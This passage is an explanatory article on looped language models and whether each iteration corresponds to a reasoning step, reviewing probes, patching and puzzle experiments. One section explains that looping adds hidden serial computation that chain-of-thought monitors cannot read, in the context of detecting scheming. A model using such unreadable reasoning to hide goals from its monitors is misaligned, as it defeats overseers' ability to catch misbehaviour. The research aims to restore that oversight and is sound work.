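# Whether looped language models reason in steps: why results from algorithmic tasks may not carry over to ordinary text

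## Looped language models and the idea of one step per iteration

A looped language model runs its internal state through the same block of layers several times before it produces each token (a word or a fragment of a word), whereas an ordinary language model runs each layer once per token. The idea dates from the Universal Transformer of 2018 but received little attention until about 2025, when research groups trained looped models with billions of parameters on ordinary text. It reached the general press in September 2026, when Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, relayed a report that OpenAI had built looping into part of its GPT-6 Astra model.

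Researchers understand how to build the loop much better than what each pass does. On small puzzles with a known solution, they have matched each pass to a fixed number of steps in that solution. If the same held for models trained on ordinary text, someone could in principle follow a model's unwritten reasoning pass by pass.

### How a layer changes the state

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns every token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers that often runs to a few thousand entries. The vectors for all the tokens together make up the state, which researchers also call the residual stream. Each layer changes the state in two moves. Its attention part works out, for every position in the text, how much weight to give to that position and to each earlier one, and adds a weighted mixture of their contents. Its feed-forward part (usually abbreviated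 MLP) then processes each position separately and adds the result. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, write the update, some rescaling aside, as

x̂ = x + Attn(x)
x′ = x̂ + MLP(x̂)

where x is the state before the layer and x′ the state after it. Both parts add to the state, so what an early layer writes stays available to later layers unless something overwrites it. After the last layer, an output layer converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model emits one token, appends it to the text and starts over.

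A language model's layers run in sequence, which limits how many steps it can do before it outputs a token when each step depends on the last. Suppose a prompt lists who manages whom, and the question is who Ana's boss's boss is. One layer has to look up Ana's boss before a later layer can look up that person's boss. A model that follows the chain one link at a time needs a later layer for each new link.

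A looped model gets more layers in sequence without storing more of them. Write h(t) for the state after iteration t, where an iteration is one complete pass through the repeated block. Then, in the notation of Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*,

h(t+1) = F(h(t), e)

F is the whole block, with the same weights at every iteration, and e is the encoded prompt. Some designs supply e again at every iteration, which is known as input injection. Others supply e only once, as the starting state, so F's only input is h(t).

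The effective depth of a model is the total number of layer applications in one forward pass, counting repeats. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, compared a four-layer block that runs eight times with a stack of 32 distinct layers. Both have an effective depth of 32, but the looped model has 3.22 million parameters and the stack has 25.72 million. Looping saves storage rather than computation, since, as the machine-learning writer Raschka points out, running 22 layers twice takes about as much computation as running 44 different ones.

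*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes two ways to think of a looped language model, as "a deeper transformer that happens to reuse weights" or as "one programme run repeatedly". If it is one programme, each iteration should do another round of the same job. If it is a deeper transformer, iteration 5 could do something quite different from iteration 2, because the same weights act on a different state.

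### Huginn and Ouro

Much of the evidence about loops trained on text comes from two families of open models, which differ in nearly every choice that the equation does not specify.

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters, on 800 billion tokens of general text, code and scientific writing. Two opening layers encode the prompt as e, and the state starts as random noise. At each iteration, a learned matrix merges the current state and e into one vector per position, and the same four-layer block turns these vectors into a new state. After the last iteration, two closing layers turn the state into a prediction. Huginn has eight distinct layers, and at 32 iterations its effective depth is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

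Huginn's developers drew a random number of iterations for each sequence of text during training. According to *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026), the mean was 32; most draws fell below it and a few were far above. Only the prediction after the last iteration counted towards the loss (the measure of prediction error that training reduces), and training computed the updates to the block's weights by working back through at most the last eight iterations. The developers chose input injection and the noisy start because both help the state settle at the same point, called a fixed point, wherever it began.

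Users can also choose how many iterations Huginn runs. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, it solved essentially none with one iteration and 35% or 42% with 32, depending on the rule for matching answers. Its performance therefore depends heavily on repeating the block, but we can't tell from these scores what the repetitions compute.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, made different choices for Ouro. Ouro has no separate opening or closing layers and runs its whole stack four times. The version with 1.4 billion parameters has 24 layers, and the version with 2.6 billion has 48, which the developers made by duplicating the 24. The effective depths are therefore 96 and 192 layers. Training began with eight iterations, but the developers cut the number to four when the loss started to spike. Ouro has no input injection, so the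 encoded prompt is only the starting state, and later iterations get information about the prompt only through the state passed from one iteration to the next.

Ouro's training signal differs as well. The output layer makes a next-token prediction after every iteration, and a small extra component, the exit gate, assigns each iteration t a probability p(t) of being the place to stop. For each token, training minimises

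Σ p(t) ℓ(t) − β H(p)

where ℓ(t) is the prediction error after iteration t, H(p) is the entropy of the stopping probabilities (how widely they spread) and β is a small constant. The entropy term keeps the gate from piling all its probability onto the last iteration. The effect is that Ouro's training rewards a usable answer as early as iteration 1, while Huginn's rewards one only where the random count happens to stop. A state can hold an early guess and a half-finished calculation side by side, but nothing in Ouro's objective rewards the calculation directly.

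### Step alignment

The puzzle in *Inside the Loop* is a good model case. The prompt gives the arrows of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order, a start node and a number of hops H, and the task is to name the node reached after H hops. In one example, the start is 3, H is 4, and the walk goes through 11, 6 and 2 to the answer, 9. Here 11, 6 and 2, labeled z1, z2 and z3, are intermediate results, meaning values that a procedure must compute on the way to its answer.

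Now take any procedure with intermediate results z1, z2 and so on. A looped model is step-aligned with that procedure if there is a readout g, a fixed rule that turns a state into a value, and a schedule k(t), a fixed rule that gives each iteration a step number, such that

g(h(t)) = z_k(t)

across inputs. With k(t) = t, applying g after iteration 2 gives 6 in the example, and on any other prompt it gives whichever node lies two hops along there.

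The schedule has to hold across inputs. If iteration 3 held the third node on one prompt and the first node on another, an observer who found a node there could not tell which step it belonged to. The readout g also has to be simple. Early states already contain the prompt in some form, so a powerful enough g could compute z2 from the prompt even if the model had computed nothing. In practice, researchers use a linear classifier or the model's own output layer as g, and they accept agreement on most inputs.

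One step per iteration, k(t) = t, is the version most people have in mind. Zhang and colleagues describe it as the implicit assumption behind training recipes, stopping rules and interpretability work on looped models, and they tested it. It is too narrow as a general rule. A model can complete an eight-hop walk in four iterations only if it does more than one hop in some of them, and Sesodia and colleagues found this in a model limited to four iterations. On tasks where the model must output the running product of a sequence, Zhang and colleagues found loops that solve a constant number v of positions per iteration, so k(t) is roughly v × t, with v close to the sequence length divided by the number of iterations in training.

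A looped model may not advance by the same number of steps in every iteration. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026), two-layer blocks learned an eight-step graph walk, but their progress varied from one iteration to the next. Finding k(t) for a particular model therefore requires measuring it.

If someone had g and k for a model trained on ordinary text, they could run any prompt, apply g after every iteration and record the results. This would give up to 32 results per token for Huginn at 32 iterations and up to four for Ouro. Each result would be a step with a known place in the argument, and together they would amount to a transcript of reasoning that doesn't appear in the model's output.

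### Why a transcript matters

Ordinary reasoning models write out intermediate working, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and what they write becomes input for later computation. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that a single pass through the layers takes a problem only so far, and the written working carries it further. In chain-of-thought monitoring, people or software read this working for signs of misbehaviour, such as scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend while appearing to comply. OpenAI has said that such monitoring helped it catch misbehaviour while it was training a model, though the chain of thought is an incomplete record of what happens inside the model.

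Looping lets a model do more computation between one written token and the next. The usual measure of this is hidden (or opaque) serial depth, the longest chain of dependent operations a model can perform before it must write a token. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) defines it formally as the depth of the deepest stretch of computation between points where a person can read what passes through, such as written tokens. For a standard transformer, this depth is proportional to the number of layers, according to *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). In a looped model every repeat counts, so Huginn's eight stored layers count as 132 at 32 iterations. Step alignment is attractive because it would restore readable points within that stretch.

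### Reading a state

Researchers have three standard tools for finding out whether a state holds a given intermediate result.

The logit lens takes the least work of these methods. It feeds a state from partway through the computation to the model's own output layer and lists the most probable tokens. Olszowiec and colleagues explain that this suits looped models unusually well because every iteration ends at the same place in the network as the final one, whereas a middle layer of an ordinary transformer never fed the output layer in training. (Huginn has closing layers between the loop and the output layer, so *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) also uses a second version, the coda lens.) The lens shows what the model would write if it stopped there, but it can miss anything that the state holds in a form other than an upcoming word.

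A probe is a small classifier trained to read a chosen piece of information from a model's states, such as the node two hops along. It can detect information that the lens misses. In one looped model that Sesodia and colleagues examined, the output layer gave almost no probability to a node once the walk had passed it, but a probe could still decode that node for about two more iterations. Because a probe can also score well for reasons unrelated to what the states encode, the team subtracted the accuracy of a control probe trained on shuffled labels and counted a node as decodable only if the difference was at least 0.5. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Training a probe also requires labels, so the correct intermediate results must already be known.

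Activation patching tests whether a model uses a given state. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies a state from one run (the donor) into the other after a chosen iteration, and lets the remaining iterations finish. In the node puzzle, a run that starts at 3 ends at 9, and a run that starts at 0 ends at 7. If the first run receives the second run's state after iteration 2, and the model relies on that state, the first run should end at 7 instead of 9.

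However, a state that already held the finished answer, 7, would produce the same output. Copying the state between prompts with different arrows distinguishes the two explanations, because a half-finished walk should continue along the new arrows to a node that reflects both prompts. Sesodia and colleagues saw this in only one of five training runs of the model they patched, a much weaker result than the one they got for prompts with the same arrows.

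### Three views of a loop trained on text

To complete the prompt "The capital of the country with a maple leaf on its flag is", a person would first identify the country as Canada and then name its capital, Ottawa.

One view is that the step structure carries over from puzzles to text. Sharing weights favours procedures that a block can repeat, and this should still hold when the training data changes. If a question requires identifying Canada and then its capital, Canada should appear in the state at an early iteration and Ottawa at a later one. The intermediate and final answers to other two-step questions should appear at the same iterations.

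Another view is that no single procedure works for predicting ordinary text. The next token may depend on grammar, a remembered fact, a copied name or a sum, and many tokens require no chain of steps, so training puts little pressure on the model to do each step at a set iteration. An intermediate answer such as Canada might appear at different iterations on different prompts, appear and disappear within a single pass, or never appear.

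The remaining view is that looping mainly produces iterative refinement, in which the state holds a complete draft answer after every iteration and later iterations improve it. For example, the leading answer might be Toronto after iteration 1 and Ottawa after iteration 2, with later iterations only increasing the probability of Ottawa. Decoding the state after each iteration would then give a list of answers with no reasoning between them.

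These views overlap. A loop might refine drafts because text gives it no procedure to run. Zhu and colleagues describe looped models' states as a latent chain of thought that progressively refines the representation, which fits two of the views. The views differ on what the state holds before the model reaches the answer. This is hard to check on ordinary text because, as Sesodia and colleagues observe, it has no ground truth for the intermediate states. If a readout doesn't find Canada at iteration 2, the state may not contain it, or the readout may be the wrong one.

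## The case that looping teaches models to work step by step

Suppose a transformer needs four layers to follow one link in a chain. An ordinary 32-layer model could follow eight links, but it would have to learn the skill eight times, because each group of four layers has its own weights. A looped model with a four-layer block would learn the skill once and apply it at every iteration. One reusable step should therefore be easier to learn than eight separate ones.

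Researchers call such a tendency an inductive bias, a preference for some solutions over others that comes from a model's design rather than its data. The step-by-step view depends on a bias towards reusable updates that is strong enough to shape what a model does with ordinary text.

There is good evidence that loops can replace many distinct layers. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, trained small transformers to add lists of three-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. On lists of 32 numbers, a 12-layer model got every sum right and a one-layer model got none. One layer looped 12 times got 99.6% right with a twelfth of the 12-layer model's parameters. Addition therefore takes many layers in sequence, but they can all be the same layer. However, these scores don't show what each iteration contributed, and the rest of the case depends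 on that.

### What a loop could do in theory

Saunshi and colleagues also proved that iterations can replace steps of written reasoning. If an ordinary transformer writes m tokens of working before its answer, a looped transformer with a slightly larger block can give the same answer after m iterations without writing any working.

The proof builds such a model by adding m blank tokens to the end of the prompt, one for each token of working, and keeping a counter in the state that records the current iteration. At iteration t, the block changes only the t-th blank position. Attention brings in the result from the previous position, the block processes it as the ordinary model would, and the feed-forward part converts the outcome into the token the ordinary model would write. After iteration t, the t-th blank position holds the t-th token of the working, so the model has step alignment with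 k(t) = t for every prompt.

However, the theorem only shows that suitable weights exist, and training may never find them. It also relies on the blank tokens, which ordinary text doesn't contain.

Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, avoid the blank tokens. Their looped transformer simulates any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each iteration carries out one step of an intermediate machine that simulates the Turing machine, and the model writes out only every L-th state, where L is the number of iterations per token. Raising L therefore moves more of the computation from the written text into the loop. The construction assumes that the model's memory already holds the right entries for the prompt when generation starts. The theorem doesn't settle what trained looped models compute, and Zhou and Lu conjecture that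 ordinary pretraining may struggle to teach this kind of computation, since next-token prediction gives no direct signal about the steps between written tokens.

### Gradient descent in a loop

The first evidence from training came from linear regression. The prompt gives a list of examples (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, in which every y equals w·x for some hidden list of numbers w. The model has to predict y for a new x. One way to do this is gradient descent, which starts with w₀ = 0 and improves the guess over and over:

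w_{t+1} = w_t + (1/n) A X (y − Xᵀw_t)

Here n is the number of examples, X holds the x values, y holds the y values, and A is a fixed matrix that sets how far to move w in each direction. The term in brackets is the current error. Each step applies the same formula to a new w, which is the kind of repetition a loop provides.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms*, trained a single layer to solve such problems in 20 iterations. It matched a 12-layer transformer while using a twelfth of the parameters (0.79 million against 9.48 million). Probes for the best-fitting w became more accurate with each iteration, whereas in the 12-layer model they peaked around layer 10. When the researchers tripled the size of the x values, the looped model did worse than the ordinary one, and they concluded that it had not found an algorithm that works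 on any input.

A year later, *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) analysed a simplified looped transformer with linear attention and no feed-forward part. It proved that the weights with the lowest average error carry out exactly L steps of the formula above in L iterations, and that an idealised version of training converges close to those weights. This is a much stronger result than showing that a suitable loop exists. However, the proof covers a narrow setting in which the x values follow a normal distribution, most entries of the weight matrices are fixed at zero, and the number of examples must grow exponentially with L.

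Later theory relaxed that last condition. *Bypassing the Exponential Dependency* (2024) showed that a linear looped transformer can take many gradient steps without so many examples if the examples vary by similar amounts in every direction. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) showed that the earlier error bound was no better for a multi-step loop than for a single gradient step, and proved a tighter bound under which two or more iterations beat one.

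Regression results fit both the step-by-step view and the refinement view, because every w_t is a step of a procedure and also a complete draft answer. Finding a path through a graph can separate the two views, since the second node on the path isn't a rough version of the fourth.

### Following a path around a cycle

This is why the node puzzle that Sesodia and colleagues used is useful. In the previous section's example, the path runs from 3 to 11, 6, 2 and then 9, and the task is to find the node four hops from the start. The table shows which node the state would hold under two different schedules.

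| Schedule | Start | After iteration 1 | After iteration 2 | After iteration 3 | After iteration 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hop per iteration | 3 | 11 | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| Two hops per iteration | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

With one hop per iteration, the block only has to find the arrow that starts at the current node and move to the node it points to. Iteration 1 follows the arrow from 3 to 11, iteration 2 follows the arrow from 11 to 6, and so on until the state holds 9.

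With two hops per iteration, the first half of the block replaces 3 with 11 and the second half replaces 11 with 6. Iteration 2 then goes through 2 to 9, and the remaining iterations make no more hops. Reading the state only between iterations would show 6 and 9. The nodes 11 and 2 are current only partway through the block, although a probe may still detect traces of them afterwards. A three-hop question would require a single hop in some iteration, so even this simple loop can't always make two hops at a time.

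Sesodia and colleagues trained their models from scratch, starting with one-hop questions and raising the maximum to 15 hops over the first 30,000 of 100,000 training steps. The loss depended only on the final output, so the models got no direct feedback on the nodes in between. A run counted as solving the task if it reached 80% accuracy at every hop length. The main comparison was between the four-layer block with eight iterations and the stack of 32 separate layers, at several learning rates (the size of the weight adjustments during training).

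| Cycle and learning rate | 4 layers × 8 iterations | 32 separate layers |
|---|---|---|
| 16 nodes, 0.001 | 5 of 5 runs solved it | 0 of 5 |
| 16 nodes, 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 16 nodes, 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 32 nodes, 0.0003 | longest chains of 6, 0 and 1 hops | longest chains of 1, 1 and 1 hops |

The looped model's advantage is large at the highest rate and small at the middle one, so the model with separate layers can also learn the puzzle, but under a narrower range of training settings. At the highest rate, it solved the puzzle in two of five runs when the researchers added a prediction loss at layers 8, 16 and 24. The two designs also differed in more than weight sharing, because the looped models received a marker for the current iteration and started training with some weights at zero. Without the marker, three of four looped runs still solved the task.

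The 32-node test matters because it removes a shortcut that a 16-node cycle allows. On 16 nodes, fifteen hops forwards lead to the same node as one hop backwards, so no question needs more than eight steps. On 32 nodes, only one looped run got as far as six hops. This is some evidence that looping helps with longer chains, but it doesn't show that looped models handle long chains reliably.

The two designs differ more clearly in how they reach the answer. For four-hop questions, the researchers trained probes after every layer to detect each node on the path. In one looped run, the first node became readable at layer 8, the second at layer 11, the third at layer 15 and the answer at layer 16, the end of iteration 4. Sesodia and colleagues call this pattern a staircase. In a stack of 32 separate layers that had learned the puzzle at the middle rate, the probes found no sign of any of these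 nodes until layer 26, and all four became readable by layer 30. Both models answered every test question correctly.

The pace of the staircase depended on how many iterations the model had. For eight-hop questions:

- A two-layer block with 16 iterations made about one hop per iteration in two of three runs and finished by iteration 12.
- A four-layer block with eight iterations took about two iterations over the first hop and made two hops in a single iteration later on, so it still finished in time.
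- The eight-layer block with four iterations, which has to pack hops together, reached the answer in its last one.

The model with 16 iterations also took all twelve steps forwards on twelve-hop questions, although four steps backwards would have given the same answer. Probes found each of the twelve forward nodes, but the nodes on the backward route were much harder to read. This is good evidence that looping gives models an inductive bias towards working step by step, because the model kept applying the same update when a shorter route was available.

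The patching results also favour the step-by-step view, though less clearly. The researchers copied the state from one six-hop question into another with the same arrows but a different start node. Two of three runs always switched to the first question's answer when the state was copied after iteration 2 or later. The walk is unlikely to be over by iteration 2, so the remaining iterations probably finished it. The third run switched reliably only after iteration 6, when the state may already have held the finished answer. In the stricter test with different arrows, only one run did better than chance (about 6%), and it combined the two walks in at most 19% of its answers.

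Two further results limit how much we can rely on the staircase. The model's own output layer produced the successive nodes in only one run of each design, and in the others it produced only the final answer. One run of the two-layer model also answered 99% of eight-hop questions correctly, even though a probe could never read hops 2 to 7. So even on a puzzle built to have steps, a looped model can answer correctly without leaving steps that these tools can find.

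### A frontier that moves at a set speed

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern on a different kind of problem, called a group word problem, which makes it less likely that the staircase is specific to cycles. Their models read a list of shuffles, for example ones chosen from the 24 ways to rearrange four objects. At position i, the model has to output the single shuffle equivalent to applying the first i shuffles in order. Each correct output is therefore the previous correct output followed by the current shuffle.

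In every model that learned the task, the answers became correct from left to right at the constant speed v described earlier. Zhang and colleagues call the moving edge of the correct stretch a computation frontier, and they call the rule for its speed, v ≈ n_tr / T_tr (training length over training iterations), a budget law. For example, a model trained on 32 shuffles with 16 iterations needs to solve two positions per iteration and learns to solve about that many, so it should have the first ten answers right after iteration 5. For shuffles of four objects, the measured speeds were 0.51, 1.00, 2.00 and 4.00 when training required 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 positions per iteration. Across 23 models, v was almost exactly proportional to the required speed (the exponent was 0.98, where 1 would be exact proportion).

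The law has limits. On parity, where the model only tracks whether it has seen an odd or even number of ones, the speed never fell below about 1 to 1.5, however many iterations the model had. On a set of 60 shuffles, it reached only about 2.5 when training required 4. Too many iterations can also lower accuracy. On sequences of 32 shuffles, one group of models went from 69% accuracy at 8 iterations to 97% at 16, then fell to 78% at 48.

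Zhang and colleagues used patching to check that the frontier was more than a pattern in the outputs. They replaced the state at one position after a chosen iteration and let the loop finish. This never damaged answers at earlier positions. At later positions, answers that the frontier had already passed stayed correct, while answers still ahead of it went wrong. The boundary between these two groups moved at the same speed v. The researchers measured these effects in the early iterations because they also prove that some common tests can't detect steps once a state has stopped changing.

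The result matters for the inductive bias because the models could have learned other methods. Fixed-depth shortcuts exist in theory for some of these groups, including the shuffles of four objects. Another method combines neighbouring pairs, then pairs of pairs, so the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the length. Zhang and colleagues report that standard transformers learn this second method on such tasks, whereas their looped models worked from left to right.

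They also compared models with the same number of layer applications but different amounts of weight sharing. When all the models had the same number of parameters, those with fully shared weights learned the task with 60 shuffles, but none with three or more separate sets of weights did. When models with less sharing had extra parameters, sharing no longer helped. The bias seems to matter most when parameters are scarce.

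Perhaps the cleanest causal test comes from Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*. Their prompts describe a small machine that changes its internal state with each symbol it reads, and the model has to track that state over 32 symbols. With one iteration per symbol, the answer for symbol k became correct at iteration k. The researchers then copied the vector for symbol 8 after iteration 8 from one input to another that had the same later symbols. In all 237 test pairs, and in each of ten models, the answers for symbols 9 to 32 changed to exactly those the machine would have produced from the copied state.

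Here the copied vector can't have held the finished answers, because attention in this model only looks backwards and the vector for symbol 8 contains no information about the symbols after it. Later iterations must have worked out the rest. By iteration 32, however, the earlier answers had faded, so an observer would have had to read each one at the right position and at about the right time.

### Uneven progress

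Copies of the same design can learn different schedules. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* trained twelve copies of one design, differing only in random seed, to walk eight steps round a ten-node cycle in eight iterations. In five copies, the most common prediction moved forward one node per iteration after the first iteration. In two others, it moved two nodes at a time, reached the answer by iteration 5 and stayed there. In another, it moved one or two nodes at a time. In one, it stayed still for two iterations, moved forward one node and later jumped seven nodes at once.

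A copy that had only six iterations for the same walk also changed speed, moving two nodes in each of iterations 2 and 3 and one node in each of the next three. These figures come from the most common prediction over 5,120 test cases, so they show differences between training runs and between iterations, but not whether one model moves faster on some inputs than on others.

The same study showed that the state can determine how far the block advances in one iteration. The researchers froze a trained block and added a small linear layer that adjusted the state before one more iteration. One version of this layer made the block advance by one node in 99.6% of cases, and another made it advance by two in 98.2%. The block's weights were the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the state.

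Some loops must cover several steps per iteration. Saunshi and colleagues trained a single layer with six iterations on a task that involves 32 hops backwards through a sequence of letters. It reached 99.5% accuracy, which works out to more than five hops per iteration on average. In their theoretical solution, the number of iterations grows only with the logarithm of the number of hops. Such a loop may still follow a procedure, but someone looking for one hop per iteration would miss most of the hops.

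These results are consistent with the step-by-step view if the schedule k(t) can differ between training runs, even runs of the same design.

### What the tasks have in common

Apart from regression, the tasks that produced clear steps share several features:

- Each step uses the result of the one before. A model can't look up which node follows 6 until it has found out that it is at 6. Some of these tasks do allow parallel shortcuts in theory, so the dependence is strict only for a model that takes the obvious route.
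- Each step has one correct value. The second node on a path is the same whatever method a model uses to find it.
- Training pushes the model towards steps. Sesodia and colleagues began with one-hop questions, Zhang and colleagues lengthened the sequences in stages, and Zhou and colleagues used a 35-stage curriculum. In the graph-walk study, the models had no more iterations than hops on the longest walks.
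- Every training example calls for the same procedure, so all the pressure on the shared block points the same way.

Whether a model learns the task can depend on how it is trained. Even with a curriculum, only 8 of 22 runs by Zhang and colleagues learned the 60-shuffle task with one iteration per position. With 120 shuffles, no run learned the task under the standard curriculum, but all ten did when training began with a long stage on combining just two shuffles. The inductive bias of looping therefore can't produce a step-by-step solution on its own, even when the data contain nothing else.

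### From puzzles to text

The argument for transfer is that weight sharing is part of a model's design, so the bias toward reusable updates should remain when the data changes from algorithmic tasks to ordinary text. Ordinary text also contains many short problems that take several steps. To predict the next token, a model may have to trace a variable through a piece of code, keep a running total or work out whose boss a sentence refers to. If the bias led small models to work step by step when another method was available, it should do the same for these parts of the text.

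The best evidence that the bias also appears in models trained on ordinary text comes from Saunshi and colleagues, who trained looped and ordinary models on 250 billion tokens from a general text collection. Their baseline had 24 separate layers and about a billion parameters. The table compares it with smaller models on perplexity (how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better) and average accuracy on three groups of tests.

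| Model | Perplexity | Recall of facts | Maths word problems | Simple reasoning chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 separate layers | 7.40 | 11.2% | 29.3% | 47.5% |
| 12 layers × 2 iterations | 7.90 | 9.3% | 34.3% | 51.2% |
| 4 layers × 6 iterations | 8.79 | 6.7% | 24.8% | 56.9% |
| 4 layers, no loop | 10.12 | 1.8% | 9.7% | 19.4% |

The looped models predicted text worse than the baseline and recalled fewer facts, as expected, since they had fewer parameters to store facts in. Yet they did better on the reasoning chains, and the model with two iterations also did better on the maths problems. A typical chain sets a = 1, b = 2, c = a and d = b, and the model must give the value of d, so it has to trace d to b before it can find 2. These chains are small versions of the path puzzle, and the models had trained only on general text.

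The researchers then tried to get the same benefit without a loop by training a model with 24 separate layers and a penalty that pushed successive groups of four layers towards similar weights. The penalty raised the model's score on maths problems from 29.3% to 36.4%, with almost no change in perplexity. This suggests that the gain comes from having similar weights at different depths, as the step-by-step view would predict, rather than from some other feature of looped models. A much weaker penalty lowered the score on reasoning chains, so the effect depends on how strongly the penalty pushes the weights together.

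However, these are all test scores, and the researchers did not look for intermediate results in the states of their text-trained models. A loop that kept improving a draft answer could produce the same scores. Saunshi and colleagues leave open why looping favours reasoning.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* provides some direct evidence from looped models trained on text. It estimated the average effect of the shared block on the state at different iterations. In Huginn the estimates were almost identical across iterations (a cosine similarity of 0.9991, where 1 means the same direction), and in Ouro the similarity ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. That fits a model that runs the same programme repeatedly. But an average over many inputs can hide large differences in what the block does on individual inputs, and the graph-walk study found that one block can take different steps from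 different states. The Jacobian Lens paper also found that a layer's contribution to the final answer depended more on the iteration at which it ran than on its weights, which fits the view that a looped model works like a deeper ordinary transformer.

The argument is weakest where it infers a learned procedure from an inductive bias. An inductive bias helps to choose between solutions that fit the training data about equally well. In the puzzles, every example rewarded the same multi-step procedure, and training still often failed. In text, only some tokens need a chain of steps, and the chains differ. Sesodia and colleagues don't make this inference. They note that their puzzle has a correct node at every step and that training covered every hop length, neither of which is true of ordinary pretraining, and they don't claim that the staircase would form without those conditions.

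## The case that ordinary text gives the iterations no single algorithm to follow

The view that a text-trained loop has no fixed sequence of steps to read rests on four premises:

1. Predicting the next token draws on recall, grammar, keeping track of people and things, tone and inference, and these need different amounts of serial work (operations that have to wait for one another).
2. Most of these jobs have no agreed intermediate results, so there is no z1, z2 and so on for a state to match.
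3. The state holds many features at once (a feature is a concept that the model represents, such as "this is a price"), and every pass through the block acts on all of them.
4. Different computations may therefore advance at different speeds, so there may be many schedules k_1(t), k_2(t) and so on, and no single k(t).

If all four hold, applying one readout after every iteration won't produce a transcript, because most tokens have no "step 2" for the readout to match.

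### One sentence, several jobs

The sentence below is an invented illustration. The steps in the table are ones a person might take, and a model may work differently.

*Lena paid for two £3 coffees with a £10 note, so the barista gave her £4 in change.*

| Text so far ends in | Next word | What settles it | Steps in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "with a £10" | note | a common phrase | one |
| "so the" | barista | coffees suggest a café | one or two |
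| "the barista gave" | her | the customer is Lena, usually a woman's name | two |
| "gave her £" | 4 | 2 × 3 = 6, then 10 − 6 = 4 | two |
| "£4 in" | change | a common phrase | one |

After iteration 1 of a looped model, the vector at "£10" might already favour "note". The vector at the last "£" before the 4 might hold the cost of the coffees, 6, after iteration 2 and the change, 4, after iteration 3, which gives k(2) = 1 and k(3) = 2 for the sum. That schedule doesn't apply at "£10", where there is only one step.

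### Some words take more work than others

There is good evidence that ordinary transformers do more work on some words than on others. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) tracked the layer at which a model's final prediction becomes its top-ranked guess. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, this happened at around layer 5 on average for determiners such as "the", and closer to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. Part of this gap may come from word frequency, since "the" is a safe guess before a model has made much use of the context.

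Another way to test the premise is to give every token less computation and see which ones suffer. Xiong, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *SuperThoughts*, fused pairs of neighbouring chain-of-thought tokens into single inputs, so that one pass through the main model covered two tokens. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters dropped from 72.4% to 55.6%. The researchers then let the model go back to one token per pass whenever its confidence in the second token was low. Accuracy recovered to 73.0%, and the average correct chain took 315 passes instead of 494. So many tokens can share a pass, and some can't. (A small one-layer module predicted the second token of each pair, so the drop may partly reflect the weakness of that module.)

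Looped models show some of the same variation. On school maths problems, the tokens that *LoopCD* (2026) classed as hard for Huginn were often numbers, arithmetic operators, punctuation and words that mark a new step of reasoning. Zhu and colleagues gave Ouro its exit gate partly because not every token needs many iterations. However, Olszowiec and colleagues found that, in each of eight looped models, the states settled in almost the same way on the easiest and hardest of five levels of maths problems. That may be because the solution to a hard problem still consists mostly of easy words.

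Unequal amounts of work alone don't count against step alignment, though. A loop could take one step per iteration on every token and keep the answer unchanged after reaching it, so that k(t) = t up to the last step and is constant afterward. Some models with more iterations than they needed did roughly this in the node puzzle. The argument also requires the kinds of work to differ, so that different jobs involve different steps.

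### Steps without an answer key

Nobody can say what the intermediate results for "barista" are in the coffee sentence. A model might predict the word directly from "coffees", through the idea of a café, or from which words tend to appear together. Even the sum can be done in more than one way. A model could subtract £3 from £10 twice, getting 7 and then 4, and a probe trained to find 6 would not detect this calculation.

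It is well established that researchers have no known set of correct intermediate steps for ordinary text, but the model may still compute things in a definite order. The claim that most tokens have no agreed steps is a plausible guess, not a measurement, and it depends on what counts as a step.

However, some text does require steps in a particular order. In the maple-leaf question, a model has to identify Canada before it can look up the capital. For such tokens, a researcher can write down the intermediate results in advance.

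The reply is right that such questions have ordered steps, but step alignment also requires those steps to fall in different iterations. Canada comes before Ottawa in the chain, but a model could reach both in the same iteration. One iteration of Ouro runs 24 or 48 layers, which may be enough. A model might also have seen maple leaves and Ottawa together so often that it skips Canada. Multi-hop questions are therefore the best place to look for steps in ordinary text, but a model may not follow a fixed schedule when answering them.

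### Many features in one state

The third premise concerns storage. Interpretability researchers commonly describe a state as a weighted sum of features,

h = a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 + a_3 f_3 + …

where each f_i is a direction that stands for one concept and a_i is how strongly that concept is present. A state with n numbers has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. If a model represents more concepts than that, some directions have to overlap, which is known as feature superposition.

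Overlapping directions can still work. For example, a state with two numbers can represent three features whose directions point 120° apart. The dot product of the state with a feature's direction gives the reading for that feature.

- If only feature 1 is present, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Ignoring negative readings gives the right answer.
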